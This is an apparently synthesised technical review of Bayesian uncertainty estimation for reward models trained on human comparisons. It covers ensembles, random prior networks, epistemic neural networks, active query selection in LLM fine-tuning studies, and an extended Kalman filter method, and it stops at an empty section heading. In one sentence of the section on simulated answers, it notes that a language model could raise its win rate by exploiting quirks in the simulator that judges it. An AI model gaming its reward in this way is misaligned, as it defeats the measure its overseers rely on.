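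Wilson and Izmailov also answer the objection that some ensembles, unlike a Bayesian average, never settle on one hypothesis as data accumulate. A Bayesian average assumes that exactly one hypothesis is right and settles on it given enough evidence, while these ensembles combine their members into a richer model. They say neural network ensembles behave like the Bayesian average because every member has the same architecture and trains on the same growing dataset, so the members converge on the same function.

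In *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble*, Wang, Branke and Poloczek found that an ensemble learned from comparisons better than methods that are more clearly Bayesian. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did well on numerical scores but struggled with comparisons. They attribute this to using an independent prior on each weight with data that don't determine the scale of the reward. Their ensemble of eight networks avoids the problem by rescaling each member's output before averaging. It found better designs than a Gaussian process did when simulated decision makers answered the questions. Their separate measure of uncertainty quality is less convincing because it averages the probability that a model gave to the choice actually made, which rewards overconfidence. If a person picks A 70% of the time, a model that gives A a probability of 100% scores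 0.70, while one that correctly gives it 70% scores 0.58.

### Equal votes

Bayesian inference weights each reward function by its posterior probability, but an ensemble weights its members equally. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021), which defends the Bayesian interpretation of ensembles, acknowledges that they replace the posterior with an average of single points at local peaks. A peak's weight in that average depends on how many training runs end there, not on its height or width.

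Suppose the car is in a country where most people drive on the right, and the prior makes a favourite position in the right lane three times as probable as one in the left. The two answers are equally likely whichever lane the favourite position is in, so the posterior is also three to one. Training runs that start at uniformly random positions still divide evenly between the lanes, so the ensemble gives each lane a probability of one half.

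Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025) show in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* that averaging an ensemble's members with equal weights is exact Bayesian averaging under a prior that is learned from the data and consists of isolated points. For example, if the prior gives equal weight to each trained member and none to other functions, and the members all fit the answers equally well, Bayes' rule leaves their weights equal. This is a neat explanation of why ensembles predict well, but it gives little reason to trust their uncertainty. The prior is chosen after seeing the answers and gives zero probability to every function that training did not find, so it does not represent what a learner believed beforehand.

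An ensemble also ignores the uncertainty around each peak. Wilson and Izmailov therefore put a Gaussian around every member, so that the approximation covers several peaks and the area near each one. This method needs no extra training time, and it significantly outperformed a plain ensemble on badly corrupted images.

### What keeps the members apart

Ordinary training does not push ensemble members apart. According to *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (D'Angelo and Fortuin, 2021), members differ only because of random starting weights, minibatch noise, and the number of separate solutions that training can reach.

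The loss for a linear reward with a penalty on large weights has a single minimum. After the first answer in the car example, five ensemble members with different starts would therefore all reach the same weights, (0.34, −0.34). Their spread would be zero, while the Laplace approximation gave the gap for a one-for-one trade a standard deviation of 1.18. Bootstrapping wouldn't help, since every resample of one answer is that same answer. Ensembles of neural networks disagree because a network's loss has many minima. But D'Angelo and Fortuin cite evidence that as a network grows, an ensemble's test error approaches that of a single model, because larger networks are less sensitive to where they start.

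Their remedy adds a force between members. Member i moves in the direction

∇ log p(wᵢ | answers) − Σⱼ ∇k(wᵢ, wⱼ) / Σⱼ k(wᵢ, wⱼ), with k(wᵢ, wⱼ) = exp(−|wᵢ − wⱼ|² / h).

Both gradients are with respect to wᵢ. The first term pulls the member towards a better fit, and the second pushes it away from the other members, with a strength that fades with distance. For example, if the posterior over a single weight is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, two ordinary members both end at its centre. With the second term added and h = 1, they settle 0.52 on either side of the centre, which gives them a sample standard deviation of 0.74. In the limit of infinitely many members, the ensemble converges to the true posterior.

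Pushing the members' weights apart may not make their predictions differ, because different weights can compute the same function. D'Angelo and Fortuin also built a version that pushes apart the members' predictions on a batch of inputs. On a small curve-fitting problem, this version closely matched Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, while ordinary ensembles were overconfident between two clusters of data. Wilson and Izmailov had found ordinary ensembles accurate in such a gap, so whether random starts provide enough variety probably depends on the problem and the network.

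The results on images were mixed. D'Angelo and Fortuin measured how well each ensemble told unfamiliar images from familiar ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On pictures of clothing, repulsion between predictions raised the score from 0.958 to 0.971. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of colour photographs, the ordinary ensemble scored 0.843 and those with repulsion between predictions scored at most 0.795 when the warning sign was the entropy of the averaged prediction. Using the members' disagreement instead reversed the ranking, with 0.736 for the ordinary ensemble and up to 0.758 for the repulsive ones.

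Ensembles of language reward models usually have even less variety. Members fine-tuned from one pretrained model start with identical weights except in a small new head, so the first of the three sources of difference nearly disappears. Gleave and Irving (2022) suspected this was why their own language ensemble gave poor uncertainty estimates. The reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained often disagreed about the best of 16 responses, but those models started from different pretraining runs, and few developers can afford to pretrain more than once.

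*RewardUQ* preserves some variety among heads by penalising each one for moving far from its random starting weights, and other designs add a fixed random function to each member. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) applies repulsion to an ensemble of last layers, but this ensemble cannot represent uncertainty about the features the layers share.

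### Reweighting the members or retraining them

If an ensemble is a set of plausible reward functions, it seems we can update it with Bayes' rule by keeping the members fixed and reweighting them after each answer, as with the three candidate weightings for the car.

Suppose five ensemble members start with equal weights and estimate the reward gap between the smooth drive and the fast drive as −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. If the owner again picks the smooth drive four times out of five, the best-fitting gap is 1.39, which none of the members estimates.

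| Answers so far | Weight on −4 | Weight on −2 | Weight on 0 | Weight on 2 | Weight on 4 | Spread of the weighted members | Spread if any gap is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| 40 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.40 |

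(The last column is a Laplace approximation with a flat prior.)

After five answers, two members have practically no weight. After twenty, one member has 96% of the weight. By the fortieth, nearly all the weight is on a gap of 2, and the ensemble predicts that the owner will pick the smooth drive 88% of the time instead of 80%. The Bayesian update is correct, but it can only shift weight among five fixed guesses, so the weight ends up on the least wrong one. More members would cover the values between the guesses in this one-dimensional example, but in a network with thousands of parameters, no practical number of fixed members would include one close to the best fit.

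Practitioners therefore retrain on all the comparisons collected so far, as Christiano and colleagues did with their networks and Zhou and Biyik did with their five-member baseline. This keeps the ensemble members accurate, but it took about five times as long as Zhou and Biyik's own method.

Retraining corrects the wrong guess, but it can remove the spread. In the example, all five members would move to 1.39 and agree perfectly after only five answers. Bootstrapping restores the disagreement. If, after twenty answers, the five resamples contain 14, 15, 16, 17 and 18 choices of the smooth drive, the members' estimates of the gap are 0.85, 1.10, 1.39, 1.73 and 2.20. Their spread is 0.53, close to the 0.56 in the table. Bootstrapping fails when the owner has picked the smooth drive five times out of five, because every resample is then unanimous too and the members agree far more closely than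 five answers can justify.

*Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) combines the two ideas. Before each retraining, it tests every ensemble member on the newest comparisons, which no member has trained on yet, as part of a step that resets members.

Lu and Van Roy (2017), in *Ensemble Sampling*, worked out what retraining must include for the members to be real posterior samples. They draw each member from the prior, add that member's own random noise to every observation, and then fit it to minimise

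Σ (noisy observation − prediction)² / σ² + (distance from the member's own prior draw)²,

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the observations and the prior's covariance sets the scale of the distance. If the model is linear, the noise is Gaussian and the questions are fixed in advance, each member is an exact draw from the posterior. Equal votes are then correct, because the members are already spread out in proportion to their probability. If the learner uses the ensemble to choose its questions, exactness is lost, though Lu and Van Roy prove that in the linear case the loss in performance is small with enough members. They have no such proof for neural networks.

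The penalty in *RewardUQ* has the same form as the second term in this formula, but *RewardUQ* trains all its heads on the same unperturbed comparisons. In the linear case, not perturbing the data makes the ensemble overconfident. For example, if the prior standard deviation is 1 and the true posterior standard deviation is 0.5, members with random starting points but identical data would have a standard deviation of only 0.25.

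## Ensembles with fixed random priors

The members of a plain ensemble differ only in their random initialisation, and they can predict nearly the same reward for behaviour that nobody has compared. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates this effect with small networks fitted to eleven points between −1 and 1, where the target is 0 at the first ten points and 5 at the last. The plain ensemble fitted every point and had almost no spread anywhere, even far outside that range. Bootstrapping produced a wide spread to the right of the data because some resamples left out the last point. To the left, the predictions stayed close together however far the input was from the data, because every resample had only zeros at that end.

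Unanimous answers defeat a bootstrapped reward ensemble in the same way, so its doubt has to come from a prior.

### A frozen network inside each member

The paper's remedy is to give each member a second network, with random weights that training never changes. The reward of member k is

r_k(x) = f_k(x) + p_k(x),

where p_k is the frozen network and f_k is an ordinary one, trained so that the sum explains the answers. Wherever there are answers, f_k learns to compensate for whatever p_k outputs, so the members agree. Elsewhere nothing forces f_k to compensate, and the members differ because their frozen parts differ. Each p_k acts as one draw from a prior over reward functions.

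The designer still has to choose the scale of the frozen outputs. In one test, an agent had to take small penalties to swing up a pole before it could receive any positive reward. If the frozen outputs were too small, the agent soon learned to stay still, and if they were large, it took longer to unlearn their effect. At a suitable scale it learned the task, while none of the methods without frozen networks did.

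An alternative is to penalise each member for moving away from its random starting weights, as *RewardUQ* does with its heads. In a simulated task that required a long run of unrewarded steps, this penalty gave little or no benefit, while ensembles with frozen networks solved much longer versions. The paper suggests that penalising a huge number of weights is an indirect way to control a few outputs. Starting weights also affect how well a network trains, so using them as the prior means that changing the prior can also change how well the network trains.

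### Why the method is exact for numerical data

Lu and Van Roy showed that ensemble members fitted to noisy data and their own prior draws are exact posterior samples. When the model is linear, this also holds for members with frozen prior networks.

Let g be the reward gap between two drives, with a normal prior of mean 0 and variance s². Suppose for now that the person gives n numerical measurements of the gap, y₁ to yₙ, each with normal noise of variance v. Bayes' rule gives a normal posterior with

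mean = (Σ yᵢ / v) / P and variance = 1 / P, where P = n/v + 1/s².

A member draws a frozen value d from the prior and adds its own noise eᵢ, also of variance v, to each measurement. It then trains an extra part h to minimise

Σ (yᵢ + eᵢ − d − h)² / v + h² / s².

Setting the slope to zero gives the member's estimate,

d + h = ( Σ (yᵢ + eᵢ) / v + d / s² ) / P.

This is a weighted sum of normal draws, so it is normal too. The eᵢ and d have mean zero, so the estimates centre on the posterior mean. The variance of the bracket is P, with n/v from the added noise and 1/s² from the prior draw. Dividing by P² gives 1/P, the posterior variance. The same algebra works with matrices for a linear reward with many weights.

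Without the eᵢ, the variance would be only (1/s²)/P², which is why members trained on identical data are overconfident. *Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues, 2018) proves that the spread is still exactly right without the noise for a parameter about which the data carry no information. In the example, n = 0 gives P = 1/s², so the variance is s², as it should be. Random priors therefore work best far from any data, where a plain ensemble is worst.

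### Why the proof fails for comparisons

The proof relies on squared error, which makes each member's estimate a weighted sum of its random draws. The Bradley–Terry loss, −ln σ(g), is not quadratic, so the estimate is nonlinear in d and the posterior is not normal. There is also no numeric target to add the noise to, because the person only answers "A" or "B".

A common substitute gives each answer a random weight, drawn separately for each ensemble member. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues, 2022) uses weights of 0 or 2 with equal probability, a form of bootstrapping. Suppose the owner picks the smooth drive over the fast one all five times, the prior standard deviation of the reward gap between them is 2, and β = 1. With a very large ensemble, the methods give these beliefs about the gap.

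| Method | Mean gap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 2.45 | 1.24 |
| Bootstrapped ensemble, every member penalised towards 0 | 2.13 | 0 |
| Random priors, same answers for every member | 2.26 | 0.79 |
| Random priors and random weights of 0 or 2 | 2.15 | 1.01 |

The fixed random priors keep the ensemble members apart after unanimous answers, but the members' spread is about a third too small. Random weights make up about half of the shortfall.

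Dwaracherla and colleagues found that random weights help most when some inputs are much noisier than others. On photographs with a quarter of the labels corrupted in half of the classes, ensembles with random priors alone did about as well as plain ones, and adding mild random weighting improved them. Comparisons also vary a lot in noise, from nearly coin tosses to nearly certain, so a reward ensemble probably needs both random priors and random weights.

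### Epistemic neural networks

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen et al., 2021) gives a single definition that covers ensembles and related methods. An *epistemic neural network* takes an extra input z, the *epistemic index*, drawn at random from a fixed distribution. A reward model of this kind outputs r(x, z), and each value of z gives one plausible reward function. Variation in r(x, z) across z represents uncertainty that more answers could reduce. If the output does not vary with z, the only uncertainty left is noise in the answers.

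In an ensemble of ten, z is a whole number from 1 to 10 that picks a member. In dropout, z is the mask. In a Laplace approximation on the last layer, z is a list of normally distributed random numbers that shifts the weights away from their best fit.

The learner predicts a choice by averaging the Bradley–Terry probability over z, just as an ensemble averages over its members.

The index z matters for predicting several answers together. Two models can both give a question fifty-fifty odds, one by outputting 50% for every z and the other by outputting 90% for half the values of z and 10% for the rest. If the learner asks the question twice, the first model gives a 50% chance that the answers match, and the second gives 82%. Osband and colleagues call a prediction about several answers at once a *joint prediction*. They prove that a model can predict single answers well and still lead to decisions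 no better than random guessing, which good joint predictions rule out.

Osband and colleagues' design, the *epinet*, avoids running a whole ensemble. A large network runs once per input, and a small network then takes its features together with z, a list of numbers, and adds a correction. Part of the small network is frozen, as a prior. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, a model with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two of those networks. Their proof that an epinet matches exact Bayesian inference covers only linear models with normal noise, and only the limit as the length of z grows to infinity.

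In the ImageNet test, the large network was pretrained and frozen, but part of the prior took the photograph itself as input. A reward model could use such a prior to reduce the overconfidence that comes from frozen features. If the features of a driving reward leave out the gap to the car in front, a random prior that takes the raw data as input would still give two drives with different gaps a score difference that varies with z. But the trained part would receive only the features, so no number of answers about the gap could remove that disagreement.

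### Choosing responses for Gemini Nano

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) used an epistemic neural network to choose which texts to compare. Their reward model took as input the last-layer embedding of Gemini Nano, a small Google language model. This embedding is the list of numbers the model computes for a text just before predicting the next word. Ten small networks each turned the embedding into a reward, and the index z determined which one was used. A penalty kept each network near its random starting weights, in place of pairing it with a frozen random network.

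For every prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 candidate responses, and a rule picked two of them for comparison. Answers arrived in batches of 32, and after each batch the reward model trained on a buffer of the latest 3,200. The study compared four rules:

- *Passive sampling* takes two responses as the language model produces them.
- *Boltzmann sampling* uses a single reward model and draws two responses with probability proportional to exp(reward / τ), so a small τ favours high scores.
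- *Infomax* takes the pair whose predicted choice probability varies most across values of z.
- *Double Thompson sampling* draws a value of z and takes the response that scores highest under it, then draws new values until one favours a different response.

Dwaracherla and colleagues scored each rule by having the learned reward model pick the best of 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts. They measured how often these picks beat ordinary responses from Gemini Nano. Averaged over five runs, double Thompson sampling did better than the other three rules. It needed only about a tenth as many answers to match what passive sampling achieved with 30,000.

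Boltzmann sampling was the best rule Dwaracherla and colleagues found that used no uncertainty estimates, so the margin over it is the evidence that uncertainty helped. Infomax did well early but later fell far behind. They suggest that it kept selecting responses that earlier answers had shown to be poor. Every rule's curve eventually flattened, which they attribute to the limited capacity of the reward model.

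The answers came from a simulator, a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro and trained on a public dataset of human preferences. It sampled each answer according to the Bradley–Terry probability. Two answers to the same question agreed only 62% of the time on average, which corresponds to a split of about 74 to 26. The learner therefore had to distinguish its uncertainty about the reward from a lot of noise in the answers.

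### Training the language model at the same time

The 2024 study used the reward model only to choose among responses and left the language model unchanged. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute et al., 2026) trained both models together. It started from a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on example responses, and compared four methods.

| Method | Source of the responses | Choice of each pair | Training |
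|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Random | Once, after all the answers |
| Periodic | The latest retrained model | Random | From scratch after every 25,600 answers |
| Online | The current model | Random two of 16 | A small update after every 64 answers |
| Information-directed | The current model | The most uncertain pair of 16 | A small update after every 64 answers |

The information-directed method uses an epistemic neural network with frozen priors. All its heads take as input the last-layer embedding of one shared network, the *backbone*. One head gives the best single estimate of the reward. The others are 100 frozen random networks and 100 trained ones, paired by an index z from 1 to 100, and the reward for each z is the sum of the pair's outputs. These extra heads add less than 5% to the model's parameters.

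For each prompt, the current language model generates 16 responses, which make 120 pairs. The learner computes the choice probability for each pair under each of the 100 reward functions, and selects the pair whose probability has the largest variance for human comparison. This is the infomax rule from 2024. It uses differences between rewards, so the arbitrary offsets of the random networks cancel.

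Asghari and colleagues illustrate the rule with a prompt that asks whether a comment about water intake is positive or negative. The pair of responses with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." They chose these pairs with the initial reward model, before training it on any human choices. The variance at that stage comes entirely from random networks, so it probably measures little more than the distance between the two responses' embeddings. That distance is enough to avoid asking people to compare paraphrases.

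After each batch of 64 answers, the single-estimate head and the backbone take a training step together. Each of the 100 trained heads then takes its own step with the backbone frozen. These heads all use the same answers and loss, as in the third row of the table for the smooth and fast drives, so their spread is probably too small. This matters less for choosing questions than for stating confidence, because the selection rule uses only the ranking of the pairs.

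The language model's training signal is the probability that one response beats another, minus one half. Earlier online systems of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to the signal.

### The tenfold gain and the thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues measured how often the simulator preferred each trained model's responses to the starting model's on 1,000 held-out prompts. The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 answers to match offline training with 200,000, a measured reduction of more than tenfold.

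They also project a gain of 1,000 times at a million answers, where offline training would need a billion to keep up. The experiment had only 200,000 training prompts, so this projection extends the offline curve about 5,000 times beyond its data. It fits each curve with

win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b),

where n is the number of answers and the constants a and b differ between methods. If b were the same for both, the gain would stay at ten however many answers people gave. For the gain to grow from ten at 20,000 answers to 1,000 at a million, b has to be about twice as large for the information-directed method. The formula also lets both win rates approach 100%, although the curves in the 2024 study levelled off. The thousandfold figure is therefore much weaker evidence than the tenfold one.

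The tenfold gain comes from two changes, online training and choosing questions by uncertainty. The move from offline to online training changes where the responses come from and how often the models update, and it adds the nudge. The move from online to information-directed training adds the uncertainty estimates and the rule for choosing pairs. It also replaces a linear head with a deeper one, but the deeper head did not improve the other methods, so this comparison isolates the effect of uncertainty fairly well. Asghari and colleagues plot all four curves and describe the improvement from the information-directed method as large. They give no separate multiple for either change, so crediting the whole tenfold gain to Bayesian uncertainty would be a mistake.

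### Simulated answers and a moving backbone

All the answers in this experiment came from a simulator, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, which again drew its answers from the Bradley–Terry formula. Asghari and colleagues chose a simulator much larger than Gemma so that its preferences would be complex, as human ones are. But the likelihood that the learner assumed was exactly right, which it would not be for a group of raters with different values or for a single rater who was tired. The same simulator also judged the final models, so the win rate would have gone up if the language model had learned to exploit a quirk in the simulator's scoring.

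The other weakness affects the uncertainty estimates. In the exact derivation, each ensemble member keeps one draw from the prior throughout. Here, the frozen networks have fixed weights, but their input is the embedding, which changes whenever the backbone trains. The same frozen network can therefore give the same response a different prior reward a thousand batches later. A trained head that had learned to compensate for its paired frozen network on the old embeddings may no longer do so on the new ones. Disagreement could then reappear on questions that the answers had already settled, or vanish on questions that nobody has answered.

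All 100 reward functions share a backbone that only the single-estimate head changes, so the uncertainty represented by the other heads does not affect which features the backbone learns. Asghari and colleagues list modelling uncertainty deeper in the reward model among future improvements.

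## Updating the belief after each answer

A learner that asks questions one at a time has to revise its belief after every answer. Bayes' rule allows *sequential updating*, in which the posterior after one answer becomes the prior for the next:

log p(θ | all answers) = log p(newest answer | θ) + log p(θ | earlier answers) + constant.

With a neural network reward model, the term for the earlier answers has no compact exact form, so the learner must either keep those answers and train on them again or replace them with a summary that loses some information.

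### How training on the newest answer erases old ones

The smallest possible summary is a single setting of the weights. A learner could store only these weights and update them with a few gradient steps on each new answer.

The example of the car with features for speed and comfort shows what goes wrong. Suppose training on the first answer, with ψ = (1, −1), sets the weights to (1, −1). With β = 1, the model assigns that answer a probability of 0.88. The second answer has ψ = (−1, 2), and the model assigns it a probability of only 0.05. Every gradient step on the second answer moves the weights along (−1, 2). When the weights reach (0, 1), the second answer's probability has risen to 0.88, but the first answer's has dropped to 0.27. Weights of (6, 4) would have given both answers a probability of 0.88.

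Neural networks are prone to losing what they learned from earlier answers when they are trained on a new one. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. It happens because training on the new answer changes weights that the network also uses for all its other predictions.

The learner has no record of which directions the earlier answers settled. If it also stored a belief that was certain along (1, −1) and very uncertain along (1, 1), Bayes' rule would move the weights only along (1, 1). The step that raises the predicted probability of the second answer to 0.88 would then bring the weights to exactly (6, 4).

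### What it costs to keep the old answers

Refitting on all stored answers after each new one avoids forgetting but takes longer as answers accumulate. If each refit makes only one pass over the data, 60 answers require 1,830 comparison evaluations and 10,000 require 50 million. Refitting after every tenth answer cuts the work by a factor of ten, but the learner chooses nine out of ten questions using an outdated belief.

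Starting each refit from the previous weights, known as a *warm start*, saves time and is safe for a linear reward, whose loss has a single minimum. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) found that a warm-started deep network fits the training data as well as a freshly initialised one but does worse on new examples. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) suggests that this is because a warm-started network has to overwrite features it has already learned, which is harder than overwriting random starting weights. In reward learning, those features may come from the first few answers.

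A learner can also keep only the latest answers in a *replay buffer*, as the Gemini Nano study did with 3,200 of them. This caps memory and time, but the network can forget anything that leaves the buffer. Duran-Martin, Kara and Murphy (2021), in *Efficient Online Bayesian Inference for Neural Bandits*, tested this on problems where a learner repeatedly picks an action and sees its reward. Performance dropped when they trained the features on only the last 100 observations. An existing fix, which carries over an estimate of the old features' covariance, matched their method's accuracy on one dataset but ran much more slowly.

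### A Kalman filter over network weights

PreferenceEKF, which Zhou and Biyik published in September 2026, updates on the newest answer alone and keeps a record of the settled directions. It is based on the Kalman filter, a method for tracking a hidden quantity, such as an aircraft's position, from noisy measurements. Here the hidden quantity is the network's weights, and each measurement is a person's answer. A plain Kalman filter needs measurements that depend linearly on the hidden quantity, so PreferenceEKF uses the *extended* Kalman filter (EKF), which replaces a curved relationship with its tangent at the current estimate.

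The filter has to store a covariance matrix, and one over every weight would be too large. Zhou and Biyik therefore adopt an idea from Duran-Martin and colleagues and track only 200 numbers, z, which determine all the weights:

θ = θ* + A z.

θ* is a fixed starting point and A is a fixed matrix with 200 columns, each a direction in weight space. The covariance of z has 40,000 entries.

The method starts as follows.

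1. *Warm-up training.* The learner trains the full network on eight answered comparisons for 420 gradient steps. The final weights become θ*.
2. *Choosing the subspace.* It discards the first 20 snapshots of the weights and keeps every second one after that, 200 in all. A singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in which a set of points varies, turns them into the columns of A.
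3. *Initial belief.* The belief over z is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 0.07 in each direction.

After each answer, the filter adds 0.0001 to every variance, as if the weights had drifted slightly, and then updates the belief. Let μ and Σ be the current mean and covariance of z, let y be 1 if the person picks A and 0 if they pick B, and let V be the assumed variance of the noise in the answer. With β = 1, the update is:

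- prediction: p = σ( R(A) − R(B) ), computed at z = μ
- slope: h = p(1 − p) · ( ∇R(A) − ∇R(B) ), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to z
- gain: k = Σh / S, where S = hᵀΣh + V
- new mean: μ + k(y − p)
- new covariance: Σ − k S kᵀ

The slope measures how much the predicted probability changes as each component of z moves. The gain converts the surprise, y − p, into a change in z. It is large in directions where the belief is wide and the answer is informative. It is near zero in directions where earlier answers have already narrowed the belief, so the filter retains what those answers established without storing them.

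In one dimension, let the prior mean be 0, the prior variance 0.07, the noise variance 0.07, the slope 1 and the prediction 0.5. The person picks A, so y = 1. Then S = 0.07 + 0.07 = 0.14 and the gain is 0.07 / 0.14 = 0.5. The new mean is 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and the new variance is 0.07 − 0.5 × 0.14 × 0.5 = 0.035, half the prior variance.

PreferenceEKF also recomputes the tangent around the updated mean five times per answer. In the example, this lowers the new mean to about 0.23.

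### The noise setting

One answer to a fifty-fifty question should not halve the variance here. A slope of 1 at p = 0.5 means that the reward gap rises by 4 for each unit of z. The likelihood of the answer is therefore σ(4z), and numerical integration gives the exact posterior.

| Update | New mean | New variance |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with noise fixed at 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.035 |
| Filter with noise p(1 − p) = 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.055 |
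| Exact Bayes' rule | 0.11 | 0.057 |

A yes-or-no answer with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when both answers are equally likely. Chang, Durán-Martín and colleagues (2023), in *Low-rank extended Kalman filtering for online learning of neural networks*, set the noise to this variance for classification, and in the example it nearly reproduces the exact answer. Zhou and Biyik use a constant 0.07 to allow for mistaken answers. That is the variance of an answer from someone who errs about 8% of the time, so when both answers are equally likely, the filter treats the answer as about 3.6 times as informative as it is under the Bradley–Terry likelihood.

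The error reverses when an answer contradicts a confident prediction. If the model gave the person's choice a probability of 0.01, the update moves the mean by 0.04 with constant noise and by 0.27 with noise of p(1 − p). Zhou and Biyik present small updates to confident predictions as a sensible consequence of the linearised formula, but small updates also slow the correction of a model that is confidently wrong.

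Zhou and Biyik found that performance was sensitive to all three noise settings. With a wide prior and little answer noise, the fit improved for a few questions and then steadily declined. With a narrow prior and a lot of answer noise, the model barely learned. In the one-dimensional example, tripling the prior variance and dividing the noise by three raises the gain from 0.5 to 0.9, and reversing both changes lowers it to 0.1. A drift much larger than 0.0001 prevented learning, and a tiny one made the arithmetic unstable. They chose the values by searching in steps of about a factor of three. Someone with 60 answers from one real person would have few to spare for such a search.

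### How well the filter learned

Zhou and Biyik compared five methods on 12 simulated control tasks, including walking robots, a robot hand twirling a pen and maze navigation. After the eight warm-up comparisons, each method selected 60 pairs of 50-step clips to compare from a pool of 150,000 pairs. A program generated the answers from the true reward using the Bradley–Terry formula, and roughly 5 to 15% of them were wrong. Zhou and Biyik repeated each run with 12 random seeds and measured fit by the log-probability that the model gave to 3,000 held-out answers.

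The filter took about 12 minutes with actively chosen questions, compared with about 355 minutes for a Laplace approximation over the whole network and 780 for last-layer sampling. It was faster largely because the other two methods refit on all the answers each time.

The table summarises each learning curve by its normalised area, a score that improves with both faster learning and a better final fit. The gain from choosing questions is the difference between asking the most informative question and asking at random.

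| Method | Gain from choosing questions | Filter's lead over the method, both choosing questions |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 (p = 0.077) | – |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 (p < 0.001) | 0.05 (p < 0.001) |
| Dropout | −0.02 (p = 0.825) | 0.25 (p < 0.001) |
| Laplace | 0.04 (p = 0.011) | 0.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 (p < 0.001) | 0.01 (p = 0.064) |

Active querying helped the ensemble a great deal but did not significantly improve the filter. The differences in the table imply that the filter with random questions beat the ensemble with actively chosen ones by about 0.04, so the filter's advantage does not come from better questions. Part of that advantage existed before querying began, since the filter often fitted held-out answers much better than the other methods right after warm-up. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the other methods overfit the eight warm-up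 answers, whereas the filter uses them mainly to construct the subspace.

Last-layer sampling fitted about as well as the filter, so the reasons to prefer the filter are that it takes less time and does not require storing the answers.

The filter sampled 100 networks from its belief, while the ensemble had only five members. To check whether this explained the difference, Zhou and Biyik gave every method five networks, and the filter still fitted best. In a separate scaling test with three seeds, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to held-out answers was 0.80 for the filter and 0.60 for the ensemble with five networks each, and 0.77 and 0.73 with 100 each. Enlarging the ensemble therefore closed most of the gap, but each extra member is another network to train.

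In an appendix test, Zhou and Biyik cut the other methods' gradient steps per answer to match the filter's computation, so those methods revisited old answers far less. The ensemble, dropout and Laplace methods then failed to fit the preferences. Last-layer sampling still worked, and the filter was still the fastest. This is good evidence that the filter learns more from a fixed amount of computation, but a team with 60 answers and a small network can usually spare the extra minutes for an ensemble.

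The evidence on calibration is limited. On one walking task with three seeds, the filter had the lowest expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. It had the second-lowest Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, behind the ensemble with chosen questions. In diagrams that pool all 12 tasks, the filter and last-layer sampling had the lowest calibration error.

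Better-fitting reward models did not produce better agents when Zhou and Biyik trained agents on stored data. All five methods led to similar performance, about the same as or slightly below training on the true reward. Zhou and Biyik explicitly do not claim that the filter leads to stronger agents.

### Choosing the subspace, and larger inputs

The filter can update the belief only along its 200 directions. Because only eight comparisons shape those directions, many columns of A probably reflect small fluctuations in the training path rather than distinct hypotheses about the reward.

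Random directions work too, but they need a larger subspace. In tests on the same walking task, directions from the warm-up path did well in small subspaces, and random ones matched or beat them in larger ones. With random directions, the learner needs no warm-up data. When Zhou and Biyik removed the eight initial comparisons from every method, the filter still did best.

They also tested recordings of real robot arms, labelling a successful attempt as preferred to a failed one. On three tasks, the filter and last-layer sampling did best. For camera images, they trained an image network on 150 comparisons, froze it, and ran the filter on a 500-dimensional subspace of the small network above it. The filter matched an ensemble there, but freezing the image network again causes overconfidence about the frozen part. They say it is unclear whether the method will work for reward models as large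 as today's language models.

Chang and colleagues' filter covers every weight, so it needs no subspace chosen in advance. It stores the inverse covariance as a diagonal matrix plus a small number of extra directions. After each observation it adds a new direction, keeps the most important ones and folds the rest into the diagonal. On a network of 648,010 weights that classified pictures of clothing, ten directions captured nearly all the benefit, and the filter learned from fewer examples than gradient training with a ten-example replay buffer. They did not test it on comparisons, but their version for class labels handles yes-or-no answers.

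### One peak, many raters

PreferenceEKF keeps a single Gaussian, so it can represent only one peak of the posterior. Zhou and Biyik describe it as a method for a single annotator and illustrate the reason with a test on crowd-sourced human answers. No method fitted those answers well, and choosing the questions did not improve any method's results. They attribute this to the mixture of preferences in the crowd, though real answers may also be noisier than simulated ones. This was their only test on human answers, so all the strong results for PreferenceEKF come from simulated judges or success labels.

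The posterior can have more than one peak even with a single annotator. In the two-lane example, the warm-up training would settle near one lane and the filter would miss the other. Zhou and Biyik suggest particle filters, which track many weight settings at once, as a possible remedy, though these would probably take more computation.

### When preferences change

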